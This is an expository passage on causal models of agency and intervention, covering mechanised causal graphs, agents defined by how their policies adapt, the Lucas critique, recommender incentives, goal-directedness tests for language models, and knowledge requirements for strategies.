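Mu and Najib also assume that agents outside the group cooperate to avoid the outcome, which is neither default behaviour nor the worst case that "can ensure" allows for. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) traces a system's failure to particular states and lets the analyst choose whether to make a similar assumption. States outside the group that were on the failed run repeat what they did. For states that the run never reached, the analyst may assume either that they help to avoid the failure or that they help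 to bring it about. These unreached states can bear responsibility only under the second assumption.

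## Interventions an agent can and cannot respond to

When a system contains an agent, the effect of changing a variable X depends on whether the agent learns of the change before it chooses its policy. The default assumption that agents keep following the equations of the causal model is correct only for agents who don't learn of the change.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese happens to be on the left:

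0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

Now an experimenter lowers q to 0.1, doing the same thing to the cheese whether or not the mouse knows about the change. If the mouse knows, it goes left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.70. If it doesn't know, it keeps going right and its chance falls to 0.30.

Some changes don't alter the mouse's best choice. If q falls to 0.6, right is still better, and the mouse succeeds with probability 0.55 whether or not it knows about the change. In general, the probability of success is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) higher for right than for left, so knowing about a change affects the mouse's choice only if the change flips the sign of this difference.

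### Mechanised causal graphs

An ordinary causal graph of this example has three variables in a row: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). The graph doesn't show that the mouse's rule for choosing D depends on q. Hammond and colleagues therefore pair each of these object-level variables with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. Here M_D is the mouse's decision rule, M_X contains p, and M_U contains q.

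An arrow runs from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs. Two more arrows, from M_X and M_U to M_D, show that the mouse chooses its rule in light of the ice and the cheese. The result is a mechanised causal graph.

A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, so its effects can pass along the arrows between mechanisms and alter agents' decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable after the agents have chosen their policies. For example, if the experimenter moves the mouse to the right-hand square, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.9, but its decision rule stays the same. The secret change to the cheese is also post-policy. It is a soft intervention on U that leaves M_U, the mechanism the mouse responds to, unchanged.

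Despite their names, pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agent knows when it chooses. If an experimenter moves the cheese before the mouse arrives, but the mouse has no way to find out, the intervention is still post-policy.

Kenton and colleagues define the distinction through an experiment in which the mouse plays many rounds and can learn only from earlier ones. A change that applies in every round is pre-policy, because the mouse can adapt to it. A change in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, is post-policy. A lasting change can therefore have the post-policy effect at first and the pre-policy effect later. A mouse used to going right would get the cheese 30 percent of the time at first, and 70 percent once it had learned.

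### Which mechanisms matter to a decision rule

With several agents, each agent's policy can depend on the others' policies as well as on its surroundings. Hammond and colleagues use a version of the economist Michael Spence's job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The payoffs are:

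- **Worker:** 5 for a job offer, minus the cost of going to university, which is 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one.
- **Firm:** 3 for hiring a hard-working worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard-working one, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

Hammond and colleagues prove that, for an agent who responds as well as possible to everyone else, a mechanism can matter to a decision rule if and only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

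- Given what the agent observes and does, the mechanism can still affect the probabilities of the agent's later payoffs.
- The mechanism can affect the probabilities of what the agent observes.

The graph alone is enough to check both conditions. The first explains why the worker's decision rule matters to the firm. The firm's payoff depends on temperament, and what a degree indicates about temperament depends on which workers get degrees. But the worker's payoffs don't matter to a firm that already knows the worker's rule. If university became less of a burden for lazy workers, the firm would have a reason to respond only because the worker's rule would change.

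The second condition covers an odder case, where the proportion of lazy workers can affect which rules count as best even though workers know their own temperament and so should act the same whatever the proportion is. If no workers are lazy, a rule's instruction for lazy workers never applies, so a foolish instruction there does not make the rule worse. This dependence disappears if we require agents to have sensible instructions even for situations that never arise.

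### Several equilibria, several answers

The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule, and the firm's best rule depends on the worker's, so the arrows between these mechanisms form a loop. One can no longer compute each value from earlier ones. Instead, one looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. This game has three kinds:

| Equilibrium | Worker | Firm | Worker's expected payoff |
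|---|---|---|---|
| Never study | Never goes to university | Hires workers without degrees, and may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
| Sometimes study | Goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | Hires all graduates, and others with probability 4/5 | 4 |
| Always study | Always goes to university | Hires all graduates, and others with probability 3/5 or less | 3.5 |

The firm does better by hiring whenever the probability that the worker is hard-working exceeds 1/3. With no information about temperament, that probability is 1/2, so the firm hires.

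A causal question about this game has a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. Suppose someone secretly makes the worker go to university, whatever their temperament. In the second and third equilibria the firm hires graduates, so the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. In the first, the firm never expected to see a graduate, and its policy for graduates can be anything. The worker gets 3.5 if the firm hires graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. Hammond and colleagues list these two values, but any value in between is also possible, because the firm may hire graduates at random.

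They also consider a lottery that sends the worker to university with probability 1/2, and tell the firm about it. The firm now knows that a degree reveals nothing about temperament, so it hires everyone, and the worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. The same payoffs also show what would happen if the firm knew about the compulsory degree or did not know about the lottery:

| Intervention | Worker's payoff if the firm doesn't know | Worker's payoff if the firm knows |
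|---|---|---|
| University is compulsory | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery decides | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In both cases, telling the firm gives the worker the best payoff in the range. This may not be true in other games, but here the worst outcomes all involve a firm that misinterprets what it sees.

A set of answers can still support definite claims. For example, a secretly compulsory degree leaves the worker with at most 3.5 in every equilibrium. One can also report the highest and lowest values, or assign probabilities to the equilibria and average the answers.

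Observing a policy also differs from imposing one. If someone imposes the lottery rule from outside, the answer is 4.25. If an observer instead discovers a worker following the rule by choice, a model that assumes equilibrium gives no answer, because no equilibrium contains that rule.

### Changes that only some agents see

Hammond and colleagues assume that either every agent can respond to an intervention or none can. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, remove this restriction. They build all interventions from four primitive ones:

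1. Replace the rule for an object-level variable, possibly changing which variables it depends on.
2. Change a mechanism variable, for instance by committing an agent to a particular decision rule.
3. Add an object-level variable.
4. Remove an object-level variable.

Mishra and colleagues prove that this set of primitives is sound and complete. It is sound because each primitive is an intervention, meaning that it turns one game and its rational outcomes into another, and complete because some combination of primitives reproduces any intervention. To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and then specify how the agents choose. The first primitive is redundant, since one could remove a variable and add it back with a new rule, but they include it for convenience.

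Their second theorem, which is more useful, says that one can arrange primitive interventions in a sequence so that each agent's view of the game appears at some stage, whichever changes each agent knows about. At each stage, the analyst finds the agents' rational policies and fixes the policies of the agents whose view matches that stage. If the next agent doesn't know about an earlier change, the analyst undoes that change before continuing. Fully pre-policy and fully post-policy interventions are special cases.

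Mishra and colleagues suggest a job market in which the firm has a hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. Suppose the quota is full, so any hire lowers the firm's payoff by an extra 10, and the worker and firm were in the equilibrium where the worker always studies.

| Who can respond to the quota? | Worker | Firm | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Studies | Hires | 3.5 |
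| Firm only | Studies | Rejects | −1.5 |
| Both | Doesn't study | Rejects | 0 |

The worker does worst in the middle row, so an analyst who considered only the fully hidden and fully public cases would miss the worst outcome.

Now suppose the worker also has a job offer worth 4.5 from another employer, and the firm doesn't know about it. The analyst adds this offer to the original game. The worker then gets at least 4.5 without a degree and at most 4 with one, so the worker doesn't study. The analyst fixes that policy, removes the offer, adds the quota, and finds that the firm rejects everyone. Restoring the offer gives the worker's actual payoff, 4.5.

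A reward can even do harm if only some of the agents know about it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Defecting is better for each whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose someone tells only Alice that both will go free if both cooperate. From her point of view, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, but Bob will still defect. If she cooperates or defects with equal probability, they serve 4.5 years in total on average.

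This example relies on Alice being rather careless. Even with the promised reward, she never does better by cooperating, and she does much worse if Bob defects. A larger reward for mutual cooperation would give her a reason to risk cooperating.

An intervention can also change which mechanisms matter to an agent. If everyone must go to university, a degree no longer indicates temperament. The firm then has no reason to consider the worker's decision rule, so Mishra and colleagues remove the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

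### The Lucas critique

Economists knew about this problem long before anyone drew mechanised graphs. The best-known statement is by Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the use of statistical models to compare government policies. In these models, the next state of the economy depends on its present state y, on policy and other outside factors x, on random shocks ε, and on fixed parameters θ:

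yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

Economists estimated θ from past data, then used that estimate to compare the results of different future policies. Some concluded that permanently higher inflation would bring a permanent economic boom. But F and θ summarise the decision rules of households and firms. Those rules depend on people's expectations, including what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change θ.

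One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. In a model by the economist Milton Friedman, households spend a fixed share of the income they expect over the long run and ignore temporary gains and losses. Suppose this share is 90 percent, and that half of the past variation in income was temporary. The data will show that households spend 45 cents of each extra dollar. A government that uses this figure to predict the effect of a permanent and well-publicised tax cut will underestimate the extra spending by half, because households will spend 90 cents of each dollar they gain.

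Better estimates of θ would not help, because the old value may be exactly right until the policy changes. A model can forecast well under existing policies and still be useless for comparing new ones. In the language of causal games, economists were giving post-policy answers to pre-policy questions. Lucas adds that people usually adapt slowly, so the post-policy answer may be a good guide to the first few months. He credits Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight with much of the argument.

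Hammond and colleagues apply similar reasoning to British home insurance. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and then charged them more at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed banning different prices for new and existing customers, and expected renewal prices to fall. Insurers would know about the ban when setting prices, so the intervention is pre-policy. In their model with two insurers, renewing customers would pay £244 without the ban. With it, they would pay £288 at one insurer and £250 at the other.

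However, the prices under the ban do not seem to be an equilibrium. In the model, 72 percent of customers are willing to switch insurers at a cost of £38, so those with the more expensive insurer are indifferent between staying and leaving. If they stay, the cheaper insurer can attract them all by cutting its price by £1, and if they leave, the more expensive insurer can keep them with the same cut. The case illustrates well why a regulator must consider how firms will respond, but its figures are not a reliable forecast.

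### Where independent mechanisms fail

The mouse violates both parts of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Changing q changes the mouse's decision rule, and knowing that rule gives information about q. If an observer knows that the mouse usually moves in the direction it chooses and sees it always choose right, they can infer that the cheese is usually on the right without seeing any cheese.

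Kenton and colleagues conclude that a mechanism violates the principle if it is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one. The physics of the ice falls in the second category, because making the ice more slippery can change the mouse's decision rule even though the ice makes no decisions itself. The principle remains reasonable for systems without agents, but they expect it to fail for much sociological data and for data that AI systems generate while learning by trial and error.

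Mechanised graphs keep a weaker form of modularity. When q changes, the mouse's decision rule changes, but the mouse still picks whichever rule gives it the best chance of getting the cheese. Hammond and colleagues call this way of choosing a rule a rationality relation, and the analyst has to supply it. It need not describe perfect rationality, and could describe an agent that stops looking once it finds a good enough rule. But if an intervention also changed what the mouse wanted or how well it reasoned, the pre-policy answer would be wrong for the same reason the post-policy answer is wrong for an informed mouse.

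### The recommender system with its mechanisms drawn

Mechanism arrows can also overturn conclusions about incentives. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender, whose utility is predicted clicks, seemed to have no incentive to control users' later opinions, because no path in its diagram runs through those opinions to its utility. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether the incentive exists depends on how the engineers obtained the predictions, which the diagram doesn't show.

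In the toy recommender from earlier, users click once after a calm post and twice after a provocative one, but only because the provocative post agitates them. Engineers commonly train prediction models on past users' behaviour. Such a model predicts the same clicks for new users, so the recommender shows provocative posts.

If provocative posts did not agitate people, past users would have clicked 0 times after a provocative post and once after a calm one. The model would have learned this, and the recommender would show calm posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts affect users' opinions.

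The ordinary diagram is still correct. If someone calmed one agitated user, that user's predicted clicks would stay the same, because the prediction uses only the post and a model of the user's original opinions. The dependence is between mechanisms, because the rule by which posts change opinions affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues take this path to mean that the system influences users in a goal-directed way, since it would adapt if users responded to posts differently.

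They think Everitt and colleagues probably had another kind of prediction in mind. Suppose the engineers instead predict how a user would click if posts never changed anyone's opinions. The prediction is then 0 for a provocative post and 1 for a calm one, however easily posts agitate people. The recommender shows calm posts, and the original conclusion holds. The two systems behave in opposite ways but have the same ordinary diagram.

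Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that a graphical analysis of incentives is reliable only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. The recommender trained on past clicks fails this test, because an arrow runs into the mechanism for predicted clicks. The condition is often reasonable to assume for physical processes, but it is riskier to assume for any component trained on data, since training makes the component's mechanism depend on whatever produced the data. Checking it requires knowing how the system was built as well as what its parts do. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mechanised graphs might allow an analysis that works even when mechanisms depend on each other, but leave this to future work.

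## Defining an agent by how its policy adapts

A causal game labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities, and so far the analyst has had to supply those labels. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to find them by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems moved by reasons.

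The definition concerns what a system would do if it knew about the change, so the experiments must use pre-policy interventions.

### Tests for a decision and a utility

An arrow between two mechanisms in a mechanised causal graph is not enough to identify a decision or a goal. The mouse on the ice responds to both how slippery the floor is and where the cheese tends to be, but it cares about the ice only because it wants the cheese. In the redesigned recommender, the rule for predicting clicks changes with how past users behaved, but the predictor has no goal that this change serves.

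Kenton and colleagues separate these cases by cutting variables off from their effects. To cut off a variable, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects, so that they no longer depend on it, and lets any agents know. An arrow from M_W to M_V (the mechanisms of the variables W and V) is "terminal" if it passes two tests:

- M_V still responds to changes in M_W after W has lost its effects. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
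- M_V stops responding to M_W once V has lost its effects. This shows that V responds for the sake of what it can bring about.

If a terminal arrow runs from M_W to M_V, then V is a decision and W is a utility.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule is terminal. It passes the first test because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because the mouse would ignore the ice if getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position. The click predictor fails the second test because its mechanism still responds to users' behaviour even though its predictions have no further effects in the diagram.

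### From experiments to a labelled game

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm draws the mechanised graph. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second changes too. The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs, and each may need checking under many settings of the other four variables. The algorithm then applies the two tests to every arrow between mechanisms.

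The second algorithm turns this graph into a game. It labels the decisions and utilities, treats everything else as chance, and assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that if the system really is a causal game, these algorithms recover its graph and labels exactly, given five assumptions:

1. Directed paths link each agent's decisions and utilities into a single group, and each group belongs to only one agent.
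2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, including situations that never arise.
3. An agent with several equally good decision rules chooses between them by a fixed ranking, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows running into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the agents can take this into account.

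The proof shows how to detect a decision. The experimenter picks a path from the decision to the agent's utility and makes every variable on the path copy the one before it. The agent then gets a utility of 1 for choosing 1 and 0 for choosing 0, so it chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0. If the experimenter instead cuts the decision off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and by the third assumption the agent stops switching. The arrow from the utility's mechanism therefore passes both tests.

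The theorem concerns recovering a game that already exists. Its fourth assumption excludes any non-agent that would pass both tests, so only examples, not the theorem, can help show whether everything that passes them should be called an agent.

### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

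Suppose someone rewires a thermostat-controlled heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

The same reasoning applies to programs that learn by trial and error. For example, a program might be trained to collect coins wherever they appear in a video game, and then stop learning. If a coin moves, the program takes a different route but still follows the same rule of going to the coin. If collecting coins began to lower its score instead of raising it, the program would still collect them. Retraining it under the new scoring would produce a program that avoids coins. Kenton and colleagues therefore count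 the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This is a reasonable account of where the goal comes from, but a program that doesn't count as an agent is not necessarily harmless. A program that cannot adapt may still pursue coins very competently, and it could be more dangerous because it cannot detect that they have become worthless.

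### An actor, a critic and a misleading diagram

Some learning systems contain more than one agent. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses an action, and another (the critic) predicts the reward for each available action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the actual reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward.

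Suppose the first of two actions leads to a reward of 5 and the second to a reward of 2. A critic that has learned this rates them 5 and 2, so the actor chooses the first. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic learns to rate the actions 2 and 5, and the actor switches to the second. The actor pursues high ratings and the critic pursues accurate ones, but together they steer the world towards high rewards.

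The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a plausible diagram of an actor-critic system obscures the system's incentives. If the critic is the only agent in the diagram and the actor is an ordinary chance variable, the only path from the critic's decision to its utility runs through the rating of the chosen action. That path includes neither the state nor the reward, so by the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives, the system would have no incentive to control either, which is plainly wrong.

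Kenton and colleagues' algorithms avoid the mistake because they detect that the actor's decision rule adapts to how the critic rates actions, and so label the actor as a second agent. The criterion then no longer applies, since it covers only one agent. A version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. One can also leave the critic out. The diagram then contains a single agent that chooses an action to affect the state and obtain a reward, and the criterion correctly allows for an incentive to control both.

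### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model may be able to adapt to changes in what its actions do, although its parameters normally stay the same during a conversation, which suggests that it is like the coin-collecting program and not an agent. Suppose a model is tidying up a computer's files, and the user tells it that the usual delete command only hides files on this machine. If the model switches to a command that really deletes them, it has adapted to such a change.

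Whether the model's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete rule that gives a reply to every possible conversation, then training fixed it, and the user's warning is another observation. If the policy is the rule the model follows for the rest of the task after reading the instructions, then the warning changed it. Under the second definition, reading the conversation plays the role that training played for the coin collector.

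MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom helped write the original definition, lean towards the second description, since people can teach language models some things in the prompt. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) treat adaptation as a matter of degree. What they call functional agency builds on the definition and requires a system to choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In their comparison, a thermostat doesn't adapt at all, and a language model adapts to its context without changing its parameters. Some robotic grippers update their own parameters after failures, and humans can also reflect on how they learn and change it.

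Experiments suggest that language models adapt unreliably. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents had completed by typing commands into a computer and identified the assumptions behind each success, such as a tool's location or behavior. They then changed the environment to break one assumption, while keeping the goal the same and the task solvable. The agents did substantially worse. They often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy.

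*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested whether language-model agents could discover which factors affect outcomes in a changing environment. The agents' accounts were mostly correct but incomplete, and the agents could miss changes in factors they had overlooked. They gave identical assessments before and after a change in 36.3 percent of the relevant trials, and the model GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6 percent.

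Neither result shows that these systems fail Kenton and colleagues' definition, which depends only on what an agent would do if it knew about the change. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved also keeps going the wrong way. A proper test would tell the model exactly what had changed and check whether its strategy changed too. But for someone relying on the system, an agent that would adapt but rarely notices the need may be little better than one that can't adapt.

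A system may also fail to adapt because it lacks the skill to carry out a better policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that limited ability can look like the absence of a goal. The study therefore changed an agent's environment in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent coped well with these changes, but irrelevant features that resembled goals distracted it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures a model's abilities separately, and then how fully the model uses them to pursue a given goal. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities.

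### Does the modeler decide what is an agent?

The choice of variables can change which ones count as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which determines how the thermometer is built and so whether its readings are correct. Their algorithms give a different answer for each selection of variables:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
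|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These answers are compatible. The designer chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer in order to get correct readings.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more serious problem that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can describe essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' algorithms will find an agent only in the version that includes them.

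Repetition offers a partial answer. Suppose a gambler plays the same slot machines twice. The odds are the same in both rounds, so changing them changes the first payout, which affects which machine the gambler chooses next. If we leave the events of the first round out of the model, the odds affect the second choice directly. Kenton and colleagues obtain their mechanism arrows this way, treating the features that persist from one round to the next as mechanisms. This works well when a situation repeats, but it is less helpful for a driver who hears once that the obstacle detector is broken and immediately drives differently.

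Another reply is that every account of agency has this feature. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference, because each property usually thought essential to agency depends on one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a man whose garden sprinkler breaks. He has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he can still walk around his garden.

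If Abel and colleagues are right, dependence on a frame of reference is not a defect unique to the adaptation definition. But their argument doesn't settle which frame to use, and the choice can matter. For example, a company that wanted regulators to see its product as a mere tool could leave the product's regular retraining out of the causal model.

### Shared goals, slow learners and the word "agent"

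The second algorithm can also merge two agents into one. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a human and must learn the human's preferences by watching what the human does. The robot and the human have the same utility. Because terminal arrows connect that utility to all their decisions, the algorithm assigns every decision to a single agent. The example breaks the theorem's first assumption, so it is not a counterexample, but the limitation matters because cooperation is common.

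Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the human and the robot. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules form no loop. Here, the best way for the human to signal a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the best interpretation depends on how the human signals. This loop would be a reason to treat them as two agents. Treating them as one is acceptable for some purposes, since a perfectly coordinated team behaves like one agent, but it doesn't help determine which member made a mistake.

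The theorem also assumes that agents find their new best policies at once, while real agents take time to learn. Kenton and colleagues propose measuring a decision rule after learning has finished, but this requires learning to eventually settle. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how much its performance recovers, and how many kinds of change it can handle. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Whether a system counts as adaptive then depends on the timescale. A program whose developers retrain it every month may be part of an adaptive system over a year, but it is not adaptive over an afternoon. These measures improve on the original definition, though the correctness theorem covers only systems that have finished adapting.

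Finally, the word "agent" suggests more than adaptation. Kenton and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's stricter account of goal-directedness, which includes self-awareness and planning, and say that their own definition doesn't necessarily require so much. Miehling and colleagues say that functional agency has nothing to do with conscious experience and concerns only freedom over means, so a system can have it without choosing its own goals. A narrower term might have prevented some confusion, especially since Kenton and colleagues' definition counts a thermostat and its designer together as an agent. The label doesn't affect the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that a system understands its goals or is morally responsible for pursuing them.

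### Agents as compressible behaviour

Some systems seem to call for a description in terms of goals even though they can't adapt. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) define agency by which kind of description better explains a system's behaviour. They call a system an agent if it is easier to describe by what it optimises, and a device if it is easier to describe by how it responds to its inputs.

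A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is borderline, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the target temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing that network mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short.

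Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes' rule. If the two kinds of description are equally likely in advance, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumed that the triangle chose its next move based only on its last move and what was in front of it. The agent description assumed that it was heading for one of the balloons but could make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description fit far better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

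The results depend on which descriptions the observer considers. In one test, the triangle approached one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer clearly classified it as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for changes of goal, and as a device if they did not. The wall-following triangle might also have looked more like an agent if "stay close to a wall" had been on the list of possible goals.

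Kenton and colleagues make two other criticisms. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already as short as any description of it, so there is nothing to compress. The method also considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify objects that succeed by accident, such as the rock in the pipe, as agents.

The two definitions also classify AlphaGo's network differently. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would keep playing for more territory, so it fails the adaptation test. Orseau and colleagues' description is better for predicting the network's next move under the existing rules. It also requires only observation, whereas the adaptation test requires experiments that may be impractical. But a description that only fits past behaviour can be badly wrong about what will happen when the rules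 change.

### Intentional interventions

Compagno and Zennaro object to putting the agent inside the causal model. They argue that treating a person's intention as another variable with causes and effects turns the person into another mechanism. The model then no longer distinguishes what the system does by itself from what it does when someone acts on it. It may also contain a loop. For example, a heater affects a room's temperature, and the temperature affects whether someone turns on the heater. Modeling several moments in time can remove the loop, but it requires data about each moment.

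Their alternative is the "intentional intervention", which uses two copies of the causal model with the same exogenous variables. The first copy describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. The second describes what actually happens, and the agent sets one of its variables according to a result in the first:

X* = f(Y),

where Y is a variable downstream of X, and the star marks the second copy. Nothing in the second copy affects the first, so there is no loop. An ordinary intervention do(X = x) is the special case where f ignores Y and always returns x.

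In the heater example, the room's temperature T is the sum of the weather W (1 if mild, 0 if cold) and the heater H (1 if on, 0 if off). Suppose the heater stays off unless someone turns it on, and the person in the room turns it on if T would otherwise be below 0.5.

| Weather | Temperature if nobody acts | Heater setting chosen | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (0) | 0 | On (1) | 1 |
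| Mild (1) | 1 | Off (0) | 1 |

An investigator can't observe the second column. In the causal graph, the weather and the heater don't influence each other and have no common cause, so they should be statistically independent. But in the data, the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold, so an investigator who trusts the graph can conclude that someone is controlling the heater.

In the version that Compagno and Zennaro simulate, the heater would be on or off at random without the agent. The same rule then turns the heater off whenever it would have warmed the room without the agent, so the room is cold a quarter of the time. The agent is still detectable, because the weather and the heater are still dependent, but it doesn't achieve its goal.

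The method can miss agents. Someone who set the heater at random would create no dependence on the weather, and someone who always did what would have happened anyway would also go undetected. A dependence may also come from an arrow missing from the graph rather than from an agent. The method can't distinguish a thermostat from a person, because both would produce the same data. Kenton and colleagues can distinguish them by rewiring the heater.

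The second use of intentional interventions is to discover an agent's aim. For example, smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage, and an investigator wants to know which of them people smoke for. In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, removing the damage does not change how often the agent smokes, but removing the pleasure does, so the agent smokes for pleasure. This test is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, and it too works only if the agent can respond to the change.

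These inferences assume that the agent knows the true causal graph. Someone who mistook the heater for a cooler might turn it on to make the room colder, and an investigator would wrongly infer that they wanted it warmer. The inferences also assume that the agent acts faster than the exogenous variables change. If the weather turned mild before the heater had any effect, the two copies of the model would no longer share the same weather.

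Compagno and Zennaro's criticism of earlier models is only partly convincing. A causal game without policies already describes the system before anyone has chosen what to do, and adding a policy shows what happens when someone acts. Their approach keeps the agent separate from the system, but it takes the agent's rule f as given. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, f still turns it on in cold weather until the analyst supplies a new rule. A mechanised graph can represent the agent changing its own rule, because it models the rule as having causes.

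## What an agent must know in order to adapt

An agent that is free to change its policy may not know which policy to change to. This problem can arise even when nothing has changed. Suppose a thief gets one attempt at a safe with a three-digit code. The thief is physically able to enter the right code, but can't reliably open the safe without knowing which of the 1,000 codes it is. *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1985) argues that an agent making a plan has to check that it has the information the plan requires, as well as that the plan's physical prerequisites hold.

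### Knowing which action works

The coalition operator does not include this requirement. If the code is 739, entering 739 opens the safe whatever anyone else does, so the thief can, in the operator's sense, ensure that the safe opens.

Logics of imperfect information therefore specify which states an agent can't tell apart. The thief can't tell apart 1,000 states, one for each possible code. A strategy is "uniform" if it prescribes the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) explains that strategies must be uniform because nobody can follow a plan that prescribes different moves in situations they can't distinguish. This requirement excludes the plan "enter whatever the code is".

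But "enter 739" is also a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) compares three readings of "can ensure" that differ in how much the agent must know:

- Some uniform strategy works.
- The agent also knows that some strategy works, but may not know which.
- There is a particular strategy that the agent knows will work.

The thief can open the safe on the first two readings but not on the third. The third requires a single strategy that works in every state the thief can't tell apart from the actual one, and "Enter 739" works in only one of the 1,000 states. If the thief suspected that the lock was jammed, the second reading would fail too.

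*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one player secretly picks 0 or 1 and a second player wins by picking the other number. The second player knows that a winning move exists but not which one it is. The third reading also resolves the remaining problem in Kenny's card example. The player still can't ensure a red card, because no single position in the shuffled pack holds one in every arrangement the player considers possible.

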